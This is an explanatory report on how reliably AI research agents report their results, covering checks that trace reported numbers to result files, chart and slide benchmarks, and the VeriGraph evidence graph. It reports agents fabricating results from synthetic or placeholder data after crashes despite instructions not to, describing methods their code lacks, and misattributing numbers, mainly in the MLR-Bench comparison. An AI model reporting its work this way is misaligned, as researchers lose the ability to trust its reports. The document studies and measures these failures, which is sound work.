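The 1.57-second entry raises a problem for the main finding. It has the same digits as the overhead multiplier by coincidence, so it is not evidence of where the multiplier came from. The agent might have calculated the multiplier without saving it, or made it up. In either case, the multiplier gets the label "wrong source" because the same number appears in the files for something else.

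In the invented project, the mean of method B's finished runs is 71.8, which also happens to be method A's accuracy with seed 2. If an agent made up 71.8 as B's mean, a search would still find the number in A's row.

Chance matches are common in large sets of result files. In a test of their checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, and about 88 per cent still matched some value in the agent's files. Most invented numbers would probably match something too, so the split of 47 to 6 is weaker evidence against invention than it first appears.

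The type of match is more informative than the count. When the fidelity a paper reports for its proposed method equals the baseline's fidelity in the same project, a mix-up is a natural explanation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few numbers matched unrelated lines such as timers, which supports their view that misattribution was common. But they don't give a count for each pattern, so readers can't take the 81 per cent as the exact share of genuine mix-ups.

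The label "not found" has the opposite problem, since a number can be genuine without appearing in any result file. Some of the six came from earlier literature, while others seemed to be quantities that the agent derived while writing and never saved. In the invented project, a result file might contain the means 71.4 and 71.8 but not the 0.4-point lead on the slide, although anyone could calculate it from them. A few of the six had no apparent source, but the files alone can't show whether the agent invented them. Its full record of tool calls might, because it would include any calculation whose output the agent never saved.

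### Whether long runs caused the failures

An agent that works longer produces more files and has more chances to mix them up. The benchmark's raw figures fit this explanation. Submissions that passed the integrity gate took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed.

But the fast runs mostly came from different agents than the slow ones. GPT-6 Astra was the quickest and most accurate, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the longest and met fewer than two-thirds of the integrity criteria. To separate the effects, Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a regression that predicts a submission's integrity score (the percentage of integrity criteria met) from its run time. They first fitted it to all 135 submissions, then added an adjustment for each agent and each task. The second version in effect tests whether an agent's score drops when it runs longer than usual for that agent and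 task.

Without the adjustments, scores were about 3.6 percentage points lower for each doubling of run time. With them, the difference shrank to about 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.59). Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion by another method. Agents that took longer on a given paper tended to score lower, but an individual agent's longer runs were no worse than its shorter ones. These comparisons are observational, so a small effect of run length remains possible, but they give little reason to expect that stopping an agent earlier would make its numbers more reliable.

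### Comparison with MLR-Bench

Results were much more alarming in an older study, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. The 80 per cent mentioned earlier comes from ten of these tasks, in which Claude Code ran the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An LLM judge concluded that the reported results in eight of the ten were based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a genuine run.

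The agent's records showed the same "shortcutting" that Goodfire described. It often followed a crash or a missing software dependency, and it persisted even after explicit instructions not to fabricate. Human reviewers noticed some cases by reading only the paper. One pointed out that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5.

The 80 per cent from MLR-Bench and the 81 per cent from the reanalysis measure different things. Chen and colleagues' figure is the share of tasks with invalid results, while the reanalysis figure is the share of unsupported numbers that existed elsewhere in the files.

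The two methods could classify the same result in opposite ways. Suppose an agent can't download a dataset, so it generates a synthetic one, trains a model on it and saves the accuracy under the real dataset's name. The agent's paper then reports that accuracy exactly. Chen and colleagues would count the task as a failure. An annotator in the reanalysis could label the number traceable, because a result file contains the same value for the quantity named in the paper. Other integrity criteria in Into the Unknown might catch the substitution, but the hand-labelled sample was not designed to measure such substitutions.

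The difference between the 80 per cent fabrication rate and the later 1 per cent failure rate for hard-coded values does not measure a change in fabrication. Hard-coding is only one way to produce a false result, and the later rate counts individual criteria. The tasks, models and judges also differed between the two studies.

The studies overlap more on methods that a paper describes but its code doesn't implement. In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues had people verify the problems that two LLM judges had flagged in papers from two research systems. Both systems described unimplemented methods in more than half of the ten tasks, and faked experimental results were equally widespread. Into the Unknown reports a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of 135 submissions. This category is broader because it includes smaller discrepancies, but the problem persisted in many 2026 agents.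 GPT-6 Astra was the exception, with no mismatches in its 15 submissions.

### From full papers to short reports

The reanalysis is a preprint about one benchmark, and all of its hand-labelled numbers come from full scientific papers. The 99 submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process automatically contained nearly 150 eligible numbers each. A three-slide deck might contain ten, so an agent has fewer chances to confuse them and a researcher can check every one.

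Misattributed numbers are harder to identify in short reports. In a paper, a number usually comes with a caption, column headings and a description of the experiment, which helped the annotators decide what it was supposed to represent. A slide may say only "Method B: 71.8%", which could be a single run, the mean of three finished runs or the best result on validation data. The reader can't tell whether the number is misattributed until someone specifies which of these it is meant to be.

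## Figures and slides

A bar in a chart is harder to question than a number in a sentence because it shows only a height, a colour and a short label. A slide has room for only one or two sentences about the chart. Errors from earlier steps can carry over into the chart and the slide, and drawing the chart and condensing the analysis can introduce new ones.

### How an agent draws a figure

An agent makes a figure by writing plotting code and running it. If the harness returns the image, the agent checks it for faults and revises the code until it finds no more. Without the image, the agent can tell that the code ran but can't see visual faults, such as a title that covers half the plot.

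Even with the image, the model can find only faults that are visible in it. A chart of the wrong column looks like any other chart. These are some of the faults that could occur in the invented project:

| Fault | Example | Does the image show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped text | The label "Method B" runs off the edge | Yes |
| Unreadable legend | The legend covers the curves | Yes |
| Shortened axis | The accuracy axis starts at 71, so B's bar is twice as tall as A's | Yes, to someone who reads the axis |
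| Wrong column | The bars show validation accuracy instead of test accuracy | No |
| Hidden smoothing | Each point is an average of its neighbours, so a brief collapse in accuracy disappears | No |
| Dropped runs | B's bar leaves out the two crashed runs | No |
| Unexplained error bars | The caption doesn't say what the bars measure | No |

The last fault can change how strong a result looks. An error bar may show the standard deviation (how much single runs differ), the standard error (how uncertain the mean is) or a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean. For the five runs of method A and the three finished runs of method B, the lengths would be:

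| What the error bar shows | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | ±0.16 | ±0.38 |
| Standard deviation | ±0.35 | ±0.66 |
| 95% confidence interval | ±0.44 | ±1.63 |

Method B's longest error bar is more than four times as long as its shortest, although the data are the same. An agent that uses standard error bars without labeling them will produce a neat chart in which both methods look precisely measured.

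### How often generated charts are wrong

Leading models now seldom write plotting code that fails to run, according to *RealChart2Code* (2026), a benchmark of chart-drawing code. Their main error was mapping data incorrectly, so that a chart had the right structure but showed a series on the wrong axis or with the wrong visual attributes. Open-weight models more often called functions that don't exist.

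Some mapping errors have simple causes. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025), a study of official statistics, found time axes with periods out of order because the table stored the periods as text, which plotting libraries don't automatically treat as dates. Models also plotted several regions or periods without combining the values, which cluttered the chart. In *From Charts to Code* (2025), models misapplied the rule for grouping the data, left out parts of multi-panel figures and set up legends incorrectly.

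*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in 200 first attempts at writing code to produce a required chart. The attempts came from four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The code produced a chart with at least one error in 159 attempts, and 122 of those charts had two or more kinds of error. The most common errors were wrongly drawn data, covered text and misplaced components. The count includes differences in style and proportions, so some of the 159 charts might not have misled a reader.

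These tests mostly score the finished chart. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also scores the numbers behind it. Its 1,482 tasks come from scientific papers, American companies' annual filings and reports on start-up markets. A model has to extract the relevant values, calculate the quantities to plot and write a program that draws the chart. Experts prepared the correct values for the first two steps.

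For each of these steps, the researchers computed an F1 score for how well the model's numbers matched the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. For the drawing, another model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the chart followed the request, mapped the data properly and was well presented. The table gives averages over the eight models tested on each kind of source.

| Source | Programs that produced a chart | Visual checks passed | Extracted values (F1) | Calculated values (F1) |
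|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, experimental data only | 57% | 41% | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Company filings, relevant tables only | 70% | 42% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Company filings, complete | 54% | 27% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Start-up market reports, as page images | 78% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The first row is closest to a researcher's request because the model received the experimental data without the rest of the paper. Models extracted most of the values but got far fewer of the calculated values right. They did worse at every step with the complete filings. Tang and colleagues suggest that the few useful values were hard to find among irrelevant material, or that some were lost in the long inputs.

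A chart's appearance was also a poor indicator of whether its numbers were correct. On the relevant tables from company filings, Claude Opus 4.5 passed more visual checks than any other model (57 per cent) but ranked sixth of eight for calculated values, with an F1 of 0.18. Gemini 3 Flash passed slightly fewer visual checks (54 per cent) but had an F1 of 0.48 for calculated values.

The F1 scores are approximate. The scoring compares numbers without their labels, so a model that swapped the means of methods A and B would lose no points. The scores can also be too low. On the market reports, models scored higher for calculated values than for the extracted values needed to calculate them, so some models may have used values they didn't list. Most of the models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

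In a separate test, the researchers gave four models the correct values and asked them only to draw the charts. With Python, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still passed only about half of the visual checks, and about a quarter of their programs produced no chart. With HTML, 96 per cent of their programs worked and they passed 57 per cent of the checks. The two open-weight models did worse with HTML. When eight models could choose the language, they used Python in 1,591 of 1,600 trials.

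### Whether a model notices a flawed chart

An agent that can see its chart may correct it, but only if it recognises the fault. Wu and colleagues used two tasks in ChartJudgeBench to test how well 26 models recognise faults in charts.

In the first task, the model received two versions of a chart, one with a planted flaw, and had to choose the better one. It received each of the 1,003 pairs twice, once in each order, and had to choose correctly both times. In the second task, it had to accept or reject each of 650 model-made charts. Some were meant to reproduce a reference chart, and others were meant to show a requested edit with nothing else changed. Experts had judged about half of the 650 charts faulty.

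| Model | Better of two charts | Faulty reproductions rejected | Good reproductions accepted | Faulty edits rejected | Good edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 58% | 94% | 64% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 84% | 65% | 70% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 56% | 72% | 36% | 88% |
| Average of all 26 | 35% | 50% | 75% | 42% | 82% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always identified the better of two charts, yet it accepted 42 per cent of the faulty reproductions. GPT-5.2 caught more of the faulty ones but also rejected about a third of the good ones. Accepting or rejecting a reproduction is closer to an agent's own inspection than choosing between two charts, since an agent usually has one chart and must decide whether it is finished. The agent is also at a disadvantage because it has no correct chart for comparison.

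In one example, the judge confirmed that the chart contained the requested edit but missed an unwanted change elsewhere. *RealChart2Code* describes a corresponding error in models that edit charts, called "Regressive Editing", in which the model makes the requested fix but breaks something that was correct. An agent with both weaknesses could move a legend, break a correct axis and then approve the result. Checking the whole chart after each revision is therefore more useful than checking only the last edit.

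Other tests measure whether models recognise misleading charts. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, labelled 2,604 real charts with 12 kinds of misleading design and found that detecting these remained "highly challenging" for models. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) tests 16 models on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, half of them misleading, and separates faults of design from faults of reasoning. A careful viewer can see a design fault such as a shortened axis, but the chart alone may not reveal a reasoning fault such as cherry-picking. For example, no model can tell from two bars that one method had two more runs than the other.

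### Charts from code and pictures from an image generator

Plotting code calculates the height of each bar from a value in a table. Another person can read the code, see which column it used and run it again. An image generator produces a picture from a written description, and nothing in that process ensures that a bar's height matches its value. It might draw a bar at 73 and label it 71.8, and there would be no plotting code to check.

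Some slide generators use both methods. In *Presenting a Paper is an Art* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one agent uses image generators to produce "relevant charts or diagrams" for the slides. SlideLab reuses the paper's plots and tables where they suffice and uses an image generator for explanatory diagrams that the paper lacks. This is safer because a generated explanatory diagram may connect two boxes wrongly, but it doesn't present invented measurements as results.

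### How a slide generator condenses a report

Slide generators differ in their details, but most of them plan the deck, select material for each slide, write the text and lay it out. SlideLab, which Vats, Sharma and Wang (2026), in *SLIDELAB*, built for turning research papers into conference talks, is a recent example:

1. **Plan.** One agent reads the paper and drafts several outlines, and another picks the one that flows best. For each slide, the outline gives a title, a one-sentence message, the source passage and any figures.
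2. **Write.** A further agent turns the outline into slides and marks places that need a new diagram.
3. **Edit.** An agent reorders, merges or removes slides in the finished deck, with the full paper at hand.
4. **Check.** A model looks at an image of every slide and repairs overlaps and overflowing text, in up to three rounds. A model then compares the slides with the paper to find wrong numbers and unsupported claims.

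The one-sentence message in the plan already leaves out much of the detail. In *Auto-Slides* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a qualification lost this way can stay lost. One agent checks the plan against the paper, but it counts a finding as covered if the plan conveys the essential idea. Another agent then repairs only omissions of high importance and condenses the missing material into two to four bullet points per slide.

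A plan for the invented project could pass such a check with only the finding "method B scored higher". The number of runs, the two crashes and the confidence interval all qualify that finding, so the checker may treat them as less important. A baseline, the result a new method has to beat, can be dropped in the same way, since "Method B reaches 71.8%" is a shorter bullet point without method A's 71.4%.

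*OmniPresent* (2026), which describes a system that makes slides, posters and videos together, warns that repeated condensing often drops ablation studies (experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes) and produces mismatched numbers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, says that presentation materials can simplify results beyond what the evidence supports. These warnings don't show how often caveats disappear.

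Automatic revision doesn't necessarily restore lost content. Liu and colleagues' system revises slides based on a score for appearance and stops once the score is high enough. Liu and colleagues also found a trade-off between visual design and content in automatically generated presentations.

### SlideLab and the simulated audience

Vats, Sharma and Wang tested SlideLab with ConfArena, which simulates a conference talk. Language models play a presenter, an examiner and three listeners: an expert, a learner and someone from another field. The listeners see one slide at a time and ask questions when something is unclear. The examiner, which has read the paper, looks for unsupported claims, wrong numbers and invented figures on each slide, and checks the whole deck against a list of the paper's key points.

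The test used 100 papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. SlideLab and two open-source systems, PPTAgent and DeepPresenter, each made three decks per paper, 900 in all. Two web products, Kimi Slides and Manus, made one deck per paper.

| System | Key points covered | Grounding errors per slide | Figure errors per slide | Figure use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPTAgent | 61% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 3.18 |
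| DeepPresenter | 94% | 2.08 | 0.53 | 3.27 |
| Kimi Slides | 91% | 1.48 | 0.17 | 3.08 |
| Manus | 89% | 1.81 | – | – |
| SlideLab | 99% | 0.71 | 0.26 | 3.80 |

A grounding error is slide content that the source paper doesn't support. PPTAgent and DeepPresenter both ran on GPT-5.5, but DeepPresenter covered far more of each paper and made twice as many grounding errors per slide. Covering more of a paper means making more claims, any of which can be wrong. SlideLab had the highest coverage and the fewest errors, so higher coverage doesn't have to bring more errors. SlideLab compares its slides with the paper at the end, which may have helped, but the researchers didn't test that step separately.

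SlideLab's decks averaged 19.4 slides, so 0.71 errors per slide is about 14 errors per deck. The examiner may have flagged some harmless statements, but even the best system left much for a person to check.

Kimi Slides had the fewest figure errors. It drew all its figures with code, and Vats and colleagues suggest that avoiding image generators helped. The human annotators found these figures clean but often too simple to represent the paper, which is consistent with Kimi's low score for figure use.

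This is weak evidence about drawing methods, because Kimi Slides and SlideLab also differ in everything else. In a second comparison, on 30 papers with another model as the judge, SlideLab had slightly fewer figure errors than Kimi Slides (0.14 against 0.16 per slide) but slightly more grounding errors (1.24 against 1.16). SlideLab also used different models this time, so the change of judge may not be the only reason the results differ from those of the first comparison.

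People also preferred SlideLab. Fifteen volunteers compared anonymous decks from four of the systems, and SlideLab won on 23 of 30 papers, with Kimi Slides winning the other seven. The volunteers knew the researchers, and they chose the deck they would present at a conference, which depends on much more than correct numbers.

### One false number in a deck

In a smaller test, the most useful one for a researcher, the SlideLab team inserted one false number into each of 15 good decks. They then rescored the decks with ConfArena, PPTEval, SlidesGen-Bench and *PresentBench* (2026), which grades decks against a detailed list of requirements.

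ConfArena's faithfulness score is e⁻ᵍ, where g is the average number of grounding errors per slide. The score is 1 when there are no errors and falls towards 0 as g increases.

| Evaluation | Score | Original decks | With one false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfArena | Faithfulness (0–1) | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PPTEval | Content (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.27 |
| SlidesGen-Bench | Correct answers to a quiz on the paper | 98% | 98% |
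| PresentBench | Checks against the source passed | 27.5% | 45.0% |

Vats and colleagues counted ConfArena and PPTEval as detecting the error because both scores worsened. The changes were so small that nobody who saw only the score after the error was added would suspect a false number. PresentBench's score improved. ConfArena's raw count of grounding errors responded more, rising by an average of 1.51, apparently per deck, but a reader would still have to distinguish that rise from the errors already there.

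A deck-level score averages over many statements, so one wrong number changes it little. That is reasonable for comparing slide systems, but a researcher about to present a deck needs a slide-by-slide list of suspected errors, because a single wrong number may be the main result.

### UniPPTBench's measures of coverage, faithfulness and chart fidelity

*UniPPTBench* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measures omissions and false statements separately. Each of its 126 tasks starts from a short request, a long document, a document with important figures, or several documents. The long documents average 128 pages. A language model scores each measure from 0 to 10.

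**Coverage** is 10 × Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Annotators list the source's key points and give each a weight wᵢ. The judge sets cᵢ to 1 if the deck covers the point fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all.

The judge splits the slides into N factual claims and looks for each in the source. Claim i gets a score sᵢ of 1 if the source fully supports it and 0 otherwise. **Faithfulness** is the average score multiplied by 10, or 10 × Σ sᵢ / N.

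**Chart fidelity** is 10 × Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where fᵢ is the score for each important chart and wᵢ is its weight. A chart scores 1 if the slide shows the original legibly or redraws it with its key values, labels and relationships intact, 0.5 if the slide keeps the main message but loses precision or secondary labels, and 0 if the chart is missing or contradicts the original.

Suppose a report on the invented project has four key points. The means of methods A and B have a weight of 2 each, and the two crashes and the uncertain difference have a weight of 1 each. A slide that gives only the two means scores 10 × (2 + 2)/6, or 6.7, for coverage. It scores the full 10 for faithfulness, because the report supports both claims and leaving out a caveat never lowers that score.

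The coverage score reflects the omission only because the annotators listed the caveats. If they had listed only the two means, the same slide would have scored 10 on both measures. Chart fidelity has a similar weakness, since a redrawn chart that loses its error bars could still get half credit.

The table compares several systems on these measures. "General quality" averages five broader scores, such as engagement and visual consistency. Chart fidelity comes from the tasks with important figures, and the other columns come from the long documents.

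| Source of the decks | General quality | Coverage | Faithfulness | Chart fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 9.49 | 9.55 | 6.26 | 8.40 |
| NotebookLM | 8.33 | 7.47 | 3.88 | 6.00 |
| Kimi | 6.96 | 9.48 | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| Skywork | 7.13 | 5.11 | 3.83 | 8.00 |
| People | 9.20 | 9.39 | 10.00 | 8.50 |

Manus matched the human decks in general quality and coverage, but the judge found support for only about 63 per cent of its claims. Kimi's decks had the lowest general quality of the four products but the highest faithfulness. The volunteers in the SlideLab study also made the fewest comments about factual errors on Kimi's decks. Someone choosing among these products by the look of the slides could easily pick a less accurate one.

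Zhao and colleagues also deliberately damaged some of Manus's decks. Coverage fell by 12 per cent and faithfulness by 13 per cent when they deleted or corrupted key information from the long documents. Chart fidelity fell by 22 per cent when they replaced or altered figures. General quality fell by only 6 per cent in each case. The specific measures therefore respond more than general quality does to the damage they are meant to detect, but the published percentages don't show whether they would detect a single error.

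In the same study, the researchers tested their own generator without the step that retrieves evidence from the source for each slide. Its average score on long documents fell from 6.71 to 5.25, a larger drop than from removing any other single part. An agent should do better with the result files open while it writes than with only its own earlier summary.

### Decks that start from raw runs

All these scores assume that the source document is correct. SlideLab starts from published papers, PresentBench from existing background material, and *X+Slides* (2026) from documents such as company annual reports. UniPPTBench has the widest range of inputs, but none is a set of experiment results. No published slide benchmark appears to start from raw experiment runs.

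The agent that makes a researcher's slides has often also chosen the runs, averaged them and interpreted the result, and there may be no reviewed paper to compare the slides with. If the agent first writes a summary and then builds the deck from it, a faithfulness check can only compare the deck with the summary. If the summary gives seed 1's 72.4 per cent as method B's mean, for example, a slide that repeats the error will pass the check.

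DEEPCHART comes closest to the missing test because it checks extracted and calculated values as well as the chart. But its outputs are single charts, and its sources are finished documents whose authors have already decided which results to report. A suitable test would give an agent an experiment tracker with crashed, repeated and mislabelled runs, ask for three slides, and grade the claims against the measurements. Until such tests exist, slide benchmark scores measure how well a system retells a document.

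### One slide claim, before and after

In the invented project, the agent's slide says:

> Method B improves accuracy by 0.4 points.

The subtraction is right, and a faithfulness check against the summary table would probably pass it. If the team has confirmed that a hardware fault caused both crashes, the slide could say instead:

There is no clear difference between methods A and B yet. The result was 71.8% for B (3 runs) and 71.4% for A (5 runs), a difference of 0.4 points with a 95% interval of −1.0 to +1.8. Two more B runs crashed because of a hardware fault.

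The new version is longer but still fits on one slide. It restores the baseline and the number of runs. It also includes the interval from the earlier Welch's test, which shows the audience that B could be worse than A. If the team didn't know why the runs crashed, they should say so in the last line.

The chart can also use eight dots, one for each finished run, instead of two bars. The dots take up no more room and need no error bars. They would show that B's lowest finished run scored 71.1 per cent, below four of A's five.

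## Tracing each reported number to its source

The revised slide gives method B's mean as 71.8 per cent, but that is also method A's accuracy with seed 2, so finding 71.8 in the project's files doesn't confirm method B's mean. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this kind of search on numbers they had labelled by hand, and it accepted 87 to 95 per cent of those without a proper source.

A better method has to establish which result a number came from. Either software can search for the source after the agent finishes writing, or the agent's tools can record it while the agent works.

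### How an automatic checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the source of each number in a finished paper. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same answer every time, and it shows the file entry behind each decision. It has five steps:

1. **Extract the numbers.** The program follows the same rule as the hand-labelled sample, which leaves out plain whole numbers. It also stores the words around each number. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
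2. **Index the result files.** It lists the numbers in the JSON, CSV and log files along with the words that describe them, such as a column heading. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts. It also sets aside bulk data, such as CSV files with more than 200 rows, which are rarely the source of a summary figure.
3. **Match the values.** Let v be the reported number, d its number of decimal places and u a number in the files. They match if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ, which means that u rounds to v. For percentages, the program also tries 100u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.
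4. **Compare the words.** Let C be the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words that describe the file entry. The score is s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|), where |C ∩ E| counts the words they share and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. The program keeps the highest score among the matching entries, S.
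5. **Try ten false values.** The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with v shifted up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. It then calculates p = (1 + the number of false values that score at least S) / 11. If the reported number beats all ten, p is 1/11, or about 0.09.

This p-value only shows how the reported number ranks against false ones. Unlike the p-value from Welch's test, it doesn't show whether chance could explain an experimental result.

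The program then gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1 |
| Unattributed | The value matches an entry outside the bulk data, but fails at least one of the two tests above |
| Untraced | The value matches nothing outside the bulk data |

One paper in the benchmark gave a quantity from quantum physics, the half-chain entropy, as 0.8749 bits. The better of two matching file entries was 0.87487, stored as "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. None of the ten false values scored as high, so the program certified the number.

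The encoder result of 0.1000 from the earlier list of mix-ups matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program left the number unattributed. The human annotators had labelled the first number traceable and the second "wrong source".

### The checker applied to method B

The invented project shows why the false values are useful. Suppose the words around 71.8 on the slide are "method B mean test accuracy", and each single letter or digit counts as a word. These are the scores for four entries that the result files might contain:

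| File entry | Value | Shared words | All different words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B, mean test accuracy | 71.8 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Method A, mean test accuracy | 71.4 | 4 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Method B, seed 1, test accuracy | 72.4 | 4 | 7 | 0.68 |
| Method A, seed 2, test accuracy | 71.8 | 3 | 8 | 0.47 |

If the agent saved the two means, 71.8 scores 1.00. Four of the false values (71.2, 71.4, 71.6 and 72.4) also occur in the files but score lower, so the program certifies the slide's number.

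If the agent calculated the means without saving them, the only 71.8 in the files is method A's result with seed 2, which scores 0.47. The false value 72.4 scores higher, and 71.2 and 71.6 score the same because they are also results from single runs of method A. So p is 4/11, or 0.36, and the reported 71.8 is unattributed even though it is correct.

Suppose the slide wrongly gives 72.4, the result for seed 1, as method B's mean. If the agent saved the means, two false values (71.4 and 71.8) score higher than 72.4, so the program doesn't certify it. If the agent didn't save the means, no nearby value scores as high, and the program certifies the wrong number. Saving every reported statistic under a clear name therefore helps the checker accept correct numbers and catch misattributed ones.

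### How accurate the checker is

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the two thresholds before they labelled any numbers. The program certified 85 of the 211 reported results in their labelled samples, and the annotators judged 78 of those 85 traceable (92 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 84 to 97 per cent). On papers reserved for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The program misses many correct numbers. In the reserved papers, it certified only about a third of the traceable results and 23 per cent of all results. In a group of 37 traceable numbers that it had missed, the causes were:

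- Another entry scored higher than the correct one in 18 cases, often a log line or an entry with a vague name.
- The correct entry scored just below the threshold in 13 cases, typically because the sentence contained several numbers.
- Nearby false values scored equally well in six cases, as happens in a large grid of similar results.

The word score and the false values protect against different errors. Adding the word score to a plain search raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77 to 92 per cent. Adding the false values didn't raise that share further, but it cut the share of deliberately falsified numbers that the program certified from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent. This would matter most if an agent had invented a number close to a real one.

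The researchers also replaced the word score with a comparison of meaning, using a small language model that turns text into vectors. With a threshold chosen for similar accuracy, this version certified 21 of 129 numbers, compared with 57 for the original. A comparison of general meaning can easily miss the "std" in a name such as "rel_l2_std", which marks the number as a standard deviation rather than a mean.

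An uncertified number may still be correct. The annotators judged 19 of the 31 uncertified results in the reserved papers traceable, and 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. A researcher who deleted every uncertified number would therefore delete more correct numbers than incorrect ones. A better approach is to accept the certified numbers as traced and have a person look at the rest, perhaps after a language model has sorted them.

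Looser thresholds would leave fewer numbers to check. In the reserved papers, they let the program certify just over half of the traceable results, but its certificates were right about seven percentage points less often. They also let through 4 to 9 per cent of the altered numbers.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on 99 papers from Into the Unknown, which contain 14,577 numbers. The last column of the table comes from the benchmark's own LLM judge and covers all 15 papers by each agent.

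| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers certified | Numbers in no result file | Traceability criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 75.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 62.8% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 17.3% | 6.1% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 16.7% | 5.1% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 13.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11.5% | 4.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 52.8% |
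| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 7.8% | 3.2% | 55.6% |

The certified share is a minimum, because the program misses many traceable numbers. Most of the papers missing from the table had result files too large to process. Astra's figure comes from only four papers with 113 numbers.

The researchers attribute the gap between the OpenAI agents and the others to differences in how traceable their numbers are. Their evidence is that, in the labelled sample, the program certified 50 per cent of Sol's traceable numbers and 49 per cent of the other agents'. This evidence is weak because the researchers deliberately filled about 40 per cent of the sample with certified numbers, which pushes the two rates towards each other.

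Judging by the table, the program seems to work better on some agents' papers than on others. If it certifies 63 per cent of Sol's numbers and about nine in ten certificates are right, it must find more than half of Sol's traceable numbers, compared with about a third overall. Part of the gap between agents may therefore come from clearer file names and simpler sentences, which are useful but don't make a number more correct.

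Claude Opus 5.5's results are the hardest to explain. The judge gave its papers nearly the same integrity scores as Sol's, and 99 per cent of its numbers occur somewhere in its files, yet the program certified only 14 per cent. The judge applies about 2.4 traceability criteria per paper and checks mainly headline numbers. Opus 5.5 may report those correctly while its other numbers are harder to trace.

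Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers in Opus 5.5's papers. Some were traceable but sat in sentences crowded with other numbers, which reflects a weakness of the checker. Opus 5.5 had calculated others while writing and never saved them, which is a weakness of the papers. Fourteen numbers are too few to tell which weakness matters more, and the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

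### VeriGraph: recording evidence during the analysis

Searching for sources afterwards would be unnecessary if the agent recorded them as it worked. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained an agent to do this. It analyses data in a Python session and builds an evidence graph, a network that links each statement in its answer to the data behind it. The graph has three kinds of link:

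| Link | What it connects | Example from the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | One variable to another | Three accuracies to their mean |
| Binding | A variable to a statement | The mean to "Method B's mean accuracy is 71.8%" |
| Inference | Statements to a conclusion | The two means to "Method B scored higher than method A" |

To bind a value, the agent writes a sentence with a placeholder, such as "Method B's mean accuracy is {b_mean}%", and names the variable that belongs there. The software fills in the value and keeps a copy. It rejects any sentence without a placeholder, so the agent can't type the number itself. For an inference, the agent has to list the statements it relies on and give a reason.

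The final answer consists of statements from the graph, so a reader can trace each one back to the variables it is based on. The software keeps the code cells in order rather than storing every computation link separately, and a reader can rerun the cells to see how a variable got its value.

Binding shows where a value came from, but the sentence around it can still be wrong. In an example report on card payments, the agent stated that fee rates averaged 54.3 per cent. Fees that high are implausible, so the agent probably mistook a raw number for a percentage. The link would help a reader find this mistake but didn't prevent it.

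Jin and colleagues measured how well the agent supported its answers with a grounding rate. One language model splits an answer into single factual statements. Software then selects the most similar pieces of evidence for each statement, and another model judges whether they are enough to support it:

Grounding rate = supported statements / all statements in the answers

The table compares VeriGraph with ordinary agents that also used Python. The task score combines results on four data-analysis benchmarks.

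| Agent | Task score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph, based on Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B without the graph | 62.4 | 59.5% |

VeriGraph is based on a small model, so matching much larger ones on task score is a good result. Its lead in grounding is harder to interpret. The judge checked ordinary agents' answers against evidence from the full record of their work, but it checked VeriGraph's answer against statements from the same graph that the answer was drawn from. The false statement about payment fees could therefore count as supported.

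A high grounding rate also doesn't mean an answer is useful. A version of VeriGraph that had not trained on complete tasks had a grounding rate of 95.0 per cent but a task score of only 37.8.

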